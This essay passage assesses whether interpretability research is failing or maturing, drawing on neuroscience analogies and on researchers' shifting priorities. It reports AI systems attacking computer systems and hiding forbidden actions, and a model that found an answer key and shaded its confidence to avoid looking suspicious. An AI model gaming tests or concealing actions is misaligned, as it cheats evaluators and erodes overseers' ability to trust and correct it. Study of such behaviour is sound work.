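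One success would not tell us much even if the case were random. Starting from the assumption that every success rate q between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a single success gives the probability density

f(q | success) = 2q

This distribution has a mean of two thirds, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.99, which rules out very little.

Other cases from neuroscience are less encouraging. The cortical column failed as a universal building block over seven decades of research, and the large wiring maps disappointed many of their supporters. Someone could use either case to argue just as neatly that interpretability is heading for trouble.

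The sceptics Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with five cases where excitement gave way to disappointment: synthetic images of what neurons respond to, maps of the important parts of an image, the BERT neurons, the Chinchilla circuit and sparse autoencoders. All five disappointments are real, but listing only disappointments is as selective as listing only successes.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the opposite list, of interpretability work that led to better models. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a better image classifier by using their own method of seeing what a network responds to. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in the text, helped other researchers design better models of another type. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to list all the prominent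 methods of, say, 2018 and follow each one, including those that people quietly stopped using.

The neuroscience case does support the weaker conclusion that a change of basic unit is not in itself a sign that a field has failed, though it isn't a sign of success either. Some sceptics argue that a field which chose the wrong unit has shown that it cannot be trusted. Neuroscience is a clear counterexample, and one is enough to refute that claim as a general rule, regardless of how anyone found it.

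A field can also mature without reaching the practical goal that people set for it. Méloux and colleagues mention the criticism that brain-scanning researchers learned to predict things from scans without explaining the underlying function, so the work had little clinical relevance. Conversely, the team that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested got a useful result despite having a very incomplete understanding of the model.

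### Repeated failure or growing up

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the strongest case that interpretability will fail. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists do not study by following single molecules. A model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they argue, developers could have built a far smaller one.

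This is a good argument against a complete explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a particular behaviour. A mechanic can explain why a car won't start without describing every part. Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept more of the change of unit than the title of their article suggests. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusts those patterns to change behaviour. In neuroscience, this would put them close to the population doctrine. They object to attempts to build up an explanation from the smallest parts. They also have a stake in representation engineering, which they refer to as work they have done themselves.

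Nanda and colleagues share much of the disappointment but draw a different lesson. Their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved the usual scores for reconstruction and sparsity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda admits to having learned little in the first half of 2024. The team made faster progress once it started asking what the method could do. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but poor at detecting or changing a concept the researchers could already name.

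The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first. It still considers full reverse engineering "one bet among several". The change looks more like maturing than failure, because the researchers found a test that their favourite method could fail and changed their plans when it did. They openly acknowledge that it is also a retreat from the original goal.

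A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks, and now concentrates more on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers can learn less from what models write, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reasons concern urgent safety needs more than the failure of the older programme, although a programme close to success would have been harder to set aside.

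Leo Gao defends the older aim of full understanding, comparing it to using a proper debugger, which may reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao compares partial methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time. Methods that work for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning when models change. Gao cites the sparse circuits as progress and proposes working up from an interpretable GPT-1 to an interpretable GPT-2.

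One reply to Gao argues that the goal is unattainable because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and any unexamined part might overturn the explanation. It adds that if Gao settles for an explanation that is only more reliable than the alternatives, it is unclear how this differs from the pragmatic approach. The reply still supports most of the research Gao proposes, so the two sides disagree more about the goal than about which research to do.

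Vilas and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, think interpretability can learn from neuroscience's methods. Zhonghao He and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2024. Vilas's team recommends explaining a system at several levels, covering what it does and why, which steps it follows, and which parts carry out those steps. Findings at one level then limit what is plausible at the others. On this view, the analogy with neuroscience is a reason to adopt these methods, and a field that ignores them has no claim to the same success. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often describe the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not yet settled on shared foundations. If so, "maturing" describes researchers' hopes for the field better than its current state.

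Some of the newest tools can be used without settling which unit represents a concept. Alexander describes activation verbalisers, which are AI models trained to turn another model's activations into plain English. In one test, Claude Mythos accidentally found an answer key. The verbaliser's output indicated that Mythos would give the correct answer but with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious", and Mythos did so. Verbalisers' interpretations are sometimes guesses, and the tools cannot show how they produced them. A developer might still get a useful warning from one without knowing whether the concept behind it belonged to a neuron, a direction or some unit not yet named.
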